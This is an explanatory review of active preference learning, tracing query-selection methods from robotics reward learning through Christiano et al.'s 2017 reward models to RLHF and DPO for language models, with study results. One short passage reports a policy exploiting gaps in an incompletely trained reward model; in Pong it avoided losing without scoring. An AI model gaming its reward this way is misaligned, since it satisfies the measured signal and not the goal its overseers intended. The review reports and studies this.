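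In simulation, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a linear model when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

Bıyık and colleagues had a Fetch robot play a form of mini-golf with eight targets. Ten users gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9, which the robot did not know. The two features were the speed and angle of the shot, the only things the robot could vary. Under a linear reward, the best shot always lies near a corner of the possible range, so a target in the middle can never be the favourite. Each user answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random test questions, then rated the robot's best shot under each method from 1 to 9.

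| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |

The first method was significantly better than the other two on both measures (p < 0.05). The accuracies correspond to 37 correct predictions against 31, out of 50 test answers. The ratings differ more clearly, and they suggest that in this task a flexible reward mattered more than well-chosen questions. But the task suited the Gaussian process, and a linear model could have worked if the researchers had supplied the distance to each target as a feature. Gaussian processes also become slow with many features, and somebody still has to choose them. Neural reward models can avoid that work, but they need more data.

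In 2021, Bıyık and colleagues at Stanford released APReL, a software library that collects the group's active preference-learning methods and works with any simulation built to the common OpenAI Gym standard.

### Learning weights or learning behaviour

The alignment metric scores the weights rather than the behaviour they produce. Different weights can produce the same best trajectory, and a small error in the weights can produce a bad one. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) sampled 3,000 random weight vectors for the Driver task. The weight errors were spread evenly, while the errors in the resulting behaviour fell into a few clusters. Questions chosen by information gain can therefore target differences in the weights that never affect the driving.

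Their alternative looks for two weight vectors that are both plausible but would lead to bad paths if one were mistaken for the other. For each pair, the program finds the best path under each vector and calculates how bad that path would be if the other vector were correct. It adds the two losses, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both vectors, and shows the person the two paths from the pair with the highest result. These paths differ greatly in value, so the question also tends to be easy. In Driver, simulated users had a 94 per cent chance of answering correctly, against 84 per cent with information gain.

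After ten questions in Driver, the regret and information gain methods produced about equally good behaviour, although information gain estimated the weights more accurately. The regret method did better when Wilde and colleagues added more features. It also did better for a mobile robot with 19 weights, where it had found the best path in nearly every trial after five questions.

They also examined which training error predicts how well the car will drive when the other vehicle starts somewhere else. Behavioural error correlated with error in the new scenes at 0.92, and weight error at only 0.28. Neither was useful for the mobile robot, because its features described particular places and a route through one part of the building revealed little about another.

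Wilde and colleagues used only simulated users, and their method needs the best path for every weight vector it considers, which can take a lot of computation to find. Ellis and colleagues accept the objection to information gain but avoid this requirement. In their method, the designer chooses a function that measures how similar two rewards are in practice, for example whether they rank trajectories in the same order. The program then picks the question whose answer is expected to make two weight vectors drawn from the updated belief most similar by that measure. Information gain is the special case in which the measure is the log probability of the weights.

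Ellis and colleagues tested this on artificial data, a simulated feeding robot and the quality of Reddit comments, and it beat information gain in all three. In each test, they learned the reward in one setting and used it in another, such as a different make of robot arm. Part of the advantage probably comes from their method's ability to use sample trajectories from the new setting, which ordinary information gain cannot do. The answers were again simulated.

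Changing the scene can also expose differences in behaviour. The 2017 method did this, but programs that choose from a stored list do not. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) revive the idea in a different form in *CRED*. Their program draws varied weight vectors from the belief, finds the best trajectory for each, and selects the pair with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in different environments, changing the positions of objects on a table or the surface of a road, and keeps the environment that yields the best question.

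With ten simulated users, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 in a tabletop task and 0.906 in street navigation. Tung and colleagues also ran a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task under each method. On the tabletop, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with random trajectories in random environments. In navigation, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, and only this difference was statistically significant. Participants found the CRED questions easier, giving them a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the random ones.

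Six questions is far fewer than the 70 to 100 that people needed in the batch study. But Tung and colleagues told the participants what to prefer, such as keeping the robot away from electronics, so the study measured how well the program recovered an assigned preference. The nested search also takes a lot of computation, which brings back the waiting problem that batches were meant to solve.

### What people pay attention to

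All these methods assume that a person weighs every feature when answering. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people can attend to only a few things at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but forget about its distance from a bystander. If the program bases its starting belief on such demonstrations, as DemPref does, it also learns to neglect that distance and has to use its early questions to correct the mistake.

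Merker and colleagues use an existing method to sort the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those irrelevant to the task. They keep what the demonstrations revealed about the well-taught features, make the belief flat for the neglected ones and concentrate it near zero for the irrelevant ones. Most of the uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so selecting questions by ordinary information gain produces questions about them. The program can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on, in which case the choice model leaves out the other features when interpreting the answer.

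In two simulated tasks, the corrected starting belief raised the reward the robot obtained by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain in any configuration was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. Twelve people then tried the old and new starting beliefs, each with and without explanations. After ten questions per task, the new belief and the explanations had each improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 126.68 and 71.92, p < 0.001 for both), and the two together helped more than either alone. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002). The researchers gave the program the correct sorting of features and told participants the objectives, so the study did not test what happens when the diagnosis is wrong.

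Explanations can reduce performance later in a session. In simulations with a single neglected feature, it peaked after a few questions and then declined. A person who looks only at the distance to the bystander provides no information about how to trade it off against keeping the mug upright. Some participants had a similar concern. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help. Merker and colleagues suggest directing attention to more features as the program resolves the neglected ones, but they have not yet worked out when to do so or tested it with people.

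## The deep-learning branch: Christiano et al. 2017 and its successors

The robotics methods described so far rely on features that a researcher chooses by hand. In June 2017, a month before Sadigh and colleagues presented volume removal at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that doesn't need hand-chosen features, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two video clips a person will prefer, and used it as the reward for reinforcement learning.

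Both papers build on the work of Akrour, Wilson, Daniel and their colleagues, and both assume a softmax choice model. Christiano and colleagues do not cite Sadigh and colleagues, but Bıyık and Sadigh cited both papers in 2018. The Stanford papers acknowledge a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

### Training the reward model and the policy together

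Three processes run at the same time:

1. A policy network acts in a simulated environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the policy's behaviour and shows pairs of them to a person.
3. The program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

The person can choose either clip, call them equally good, or say that they cannot compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. The reward model assigns a number to each time step, and the sum over a clip takes the place of w·Φ in the softmax. Training minimises the cross-entropy between predictions and answers:

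loss = −Σ [μ_A log P(A) + μ_B log P(B)]

If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0; for a tie, both are 0.5. An answer adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gave it 0.1. The model also assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps its predictions between 0.05 and 0.95. With a plain softmax, the predicted probability of a mistake is close to zero when one option is much better.

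To choose queries, the program trains three reward models, each on its own random resample of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it will show and keeps those on which the three predictions have the highest variance. This *ensemble disagreement* replaces the belief over w. If the two candidates in the running example formed an ensemble, the variance of P(A) would be 0.017 for Query 1, 0.053 for Query 2 and 0 for an identical pair. Information gain ranks the three pairs in the same order, so the rule avoids the main flaw of volume removal. But three networks may be a poor sample of all the rewards that fit the answers.

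### What the method learned

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each already had a reward function, which they hid from the program and used to score the results. With 700 human answers per robot task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as answers computed from that reward to equally efficient.

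With 5,500 human answers per game, the Atari results were more mixed. The program never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the standard algorithm rarely overtakes by random exploration. The program beat it because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Each result with human answers comes from a single run.

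The method also learned behaviour for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, which the researchers answered themselves in less than an hour.

People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When they gave it only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, which could make rallies extremely long.

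NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews alongside it. Two of the reviewers judged the method a small advance on earlier preference-based work. Christiano and colleagues themselves present scale as their main contribution.

### How the two branches differ

| | Berkeley and Stanford, 2017 to 2018 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person compares | Two whole trajectories from the same start | Two short clips, usually from different starts |
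| Reward | w·Φ, with a few hand-picked features | Neural network on robot states or screen images |
| Uncertainty | Probability distribution over w | Disagreement among three networks |
| Source of queries | Optimised or sampled trajectories | Behaviour of the policy during training |
| Human answers | 10 to 150 per person | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game |
| Who answers | Study participants with their own preferences | Mostly contractors with written instructions |
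| What the program optimises | A trajectory for the learned weights | A policy, while the reward model is still learning |

The numbers of answers do not show which branch learns more efficiently, because a linear model is given the relevant features and only has to learn their weights, while a neural network also has to learn the features. Christiano and colleagues note that the true rewards in the robot tasks were all quadratic functions of the inputs, so a simpler model could have learned them.

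The people answering also had different roles. For the hopping robot, contractors were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. Their answers tested whether the program could recover a goal that the researchers had set. In the Stanford studies, participants gave their own preferences.

### When choosing questions did not help

Christiano and colleagues call their selection rule "a crude approximation". When they compared it with random selection, using answers computed from the true reward, it made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, read the same results as an improvement on about three quarters of the tasks. Each result is an average of five runs for robot tasks and three for games, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

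There was also an economic argument against choosing questions more carefully. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 answers took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on answers already had diminishing returns. On their figures, halving the number of answers would reduce the total from $61 to $43, before adding the cost of finding better questions. But the argument assumes that an answer takes less than four seconds and needs no expertise, so it does not apply to someone teaching a robot at home or a doctor comparing two pieces of medical advice.

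Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) left active selection out of their follow-up on Atari. In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, an Oxford master's dissertation, Clarke (2019) tested seven possible reasons for the mixed results. Most of the experiments used CartPole, a simple task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, with answers computed from the true reward.

Batch size was one cause, since choosing ten queries at once took more answers to solve CartPole than choosing them one at a time. The ten queries overlapped, as they had in the Stanford batches. But even with single queries, none of four selection rules beat random choice. When Clarke added 50 copies of one pair to each pool of 50 candidates, random selection did much worse, while information gain was largely unaffected. The uncertainty estimates were therefore good enough for the fairly easy task of detecting exact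 duplicates.

The most likely explanation was that CartPole was too easy. The program needed only about 30 answers to learn it, and Clarke expected the uncertainty estimates to be poor until the program had about 50. Results on a harder task supported this explanation, with actively chosen queries beating random selection, although only three runs were done. The task was a four-by-four grid with a goal and a square of lava, where about 95 per cent of randomly generated clips contained neither and only 1 per cent reached the goal.

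Clarke concluded that active learning should help when a task needs many answers and informative clips are uncommon. Some of those clips must still reach the candidate pool, because a selection rule cannot find a clip that the policy has never produced. Wilson and colleagues' 2012 results fit the same pattern.

### The step to language models

From 2019, researchers applied the reward-model method to text. Gleave and Irving recount the early results. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a language model to continue passages in a particular style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its output to that of the original model 88 per cent of the time. But with 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the model only learned to copy the opening sentences of an article. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) collected better data and, with fewer than 100,000 comparisons, trained a model whose summaries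 outperformed human-written ones.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) a standard way to train language models. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common alternative since 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Making 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work, so language models seemed a good candidate for active learning. Gleave and Irving tried it on existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using a model with 417 million parameters. At each step the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human answer to the one it rated most informative, up to 4,096 in total. None of the three selection rules they tested did significantly better than random choice.

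One of those rules picked the comparison whose predicted answer was closest to fifty-fifty. This is essentially volume removal with a softmax, and it too can favour comparisons that people find hard. Ensemble disagreement did no better, although it should avoid this problem. In a separate test with known answer probabilities, the rank correlation between disagreement and the model's error was at most 0.36.

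Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained language model. Pre-training reduces the number of answers needed, but it may also remove the disagreement that active learning depends on. They caution that active learning might achieve more if the program could write new pairs of summaries instead of choosing from a fixed set.

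### Conflicting results since 2024

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla et al., 2024) reported a benefit from active selection. It used double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward functions from the program's probability distribution over them and pairs the top-scoring response under each. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) tested this and other selection rules on a larger scale. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, the program picked two, and another language model judged them in place of a person. The researchers then used the comparisons to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

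| How the program picks two responses | Gain of fine-tuned model | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One plausibly good, one plausibly bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

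The gains are improvements in benchmark scores over the starting model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as insignificant. Their two new rules, which select for a large gap in quality, clearly beat random selection in both columns. For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen this way gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

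The method in the last row produced the best fine-tuned model without estimating uncertainty or collecting labels, which complicates the case for active learning. For DPO, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the gap in quality between the paired responses, regardless of how the pairs are chosen. The reward-model results are better evidence for choosing questions actively, because always pairing the same two models worked badly for training reward models.

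Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. They tested four language models of up to seven billion parameters, each of which learned from comparisons of its own responses. Their active method chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain and then the response pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. It took about 20 times as long per round as random selection and did not reliably produce responses that the judges preferred.

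Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score hardly changed.

Both studies favoured large gaps, so the gap alone cannot explain why they disagree. A likely reason is that one study had more varied candidates. Thirty different models produce both very good and very bad responses to a prompt, whereas one model's responses are probably similar, which leaves a narrower range to select from.

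Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for nearly the opposite kind of question. Their reward is linear in the features, as in the robotics work, and their aim is to predict the preferred option correctly for every pair in a fixed set. If the program already knows which option wins, it gains nothing by measuring how large the difference is. Their simpler algorithm therefore asks about the pair with the highest value of

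margin of error for w·ψ − |estimated w·ψ|

A pair estimated at 0.1 ± 0.3 scores 0.2, because either option could still be better. A pair estimated at 1.5 ± 1.0 scores −0.5, even though its estimate is less certain. In one constructed example with d independent pairs, one of them a near-tie with a reward difference of ε, this scoring reduces the number of answers needed from order d/ε² to order d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 instead of 10,000.

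Zhao and Jun also report better efficiency than existing methods on real preference data. Their disagreement with Melikidze and colleagues is partly about goals. Ranking every pair correctly requires many answers about near-ties, but a user may not care which of two almost equally good responses ranks higher. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it. The theory is also less secure for deep networks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats query selection as an experimental design problem, notes that researchers have not fully studied how good the usual approximations are.

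### Neural reward models for robots

PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) became a common starting point for later work in robotics. It replaces Christiano and colleagues' learning algorithms with soft actor-critic, which can reuse old experience, and updates the rewards for that experience whenever the reward model changes.

Some later researchers have tried to learn more from the answers instead of choosing better queries. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, point out that a comparison of clips constrains only the sum of the rewards within each clip. A total of 3 over two steps could mean 1 and 2, or 3 and 0. Most methods still train the policy on the individual values. PAWS scores whole segments and learns from them, using a fixed set of comparisons.

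Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO* (2025), return to the choice of queries and combine three criteria:

- *Relevance.* The program calculates how likely the current policy would be to take the actions in each stored trajectory, and samples only from those with an above-average score. Questions about behaviour that the policy has abandoned do little to improve it.
- *Uncertainty.* It discards pairs on which all the reward models favour the same clip, and ranks the rest by the distance between the highest and lowest predicted P(A). Predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 score 0.5, while predictions of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 score only 0.04, because the models agree that the choice is close.
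- *Variety.* It groups similar queries into clusters and asks one from each, much as Bıyık and Sadigh did with medoids. Without hand-picked features to compare, it describes each query by the difference in predicted reward at every time step.

Feng and colleagues report that DUO outperformed earlier methods with the same number of queries on simulated walking and manipulation tasks, and that each of its three parts contributed.

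Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, combine the two branches by applying Stanford's information gain to neural reward models. Computing information gain requires samples from a belief over the reward's parameters, and a neural network has too many parameters for the usual methods. For example, a network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units, the layer size they used, has about 5,400 parameters, so a Gaussian belief over all of them would need a covariance matrix with 29 million entries.

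Their method restricts the belief to 200 directions in which the network can vary, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. It finds these directions by training the network briefly on a few labelled comparisons and recording how the parameters move. After each answer, it updates the belief with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm that here treats the softmax as locally linear. It then samples 100 networks from the belief and selects the query with the highest information gain.

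Zhou and Biyik compared their method with four other ways of representing uncertainty, including an ensemble of five networks. They used 12 simulated tasks, 60 queries per run and 12 runs per task, with noisy answers computed from the true reward. Their method predicted preferences at least as well as the others and ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. Information gain was the only rule for choosing queries that matched or beat random queries with all five representations. Ensemble disagreement, the rule used in 2017, did not, which suggests that the choice of rule explains part of its uneven record.

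The better reward models did not lead to clearly better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the active methods performed similarly, as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. None of the methods predicted crowd workers' labels well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, which a belief with a single peak cannot represent.
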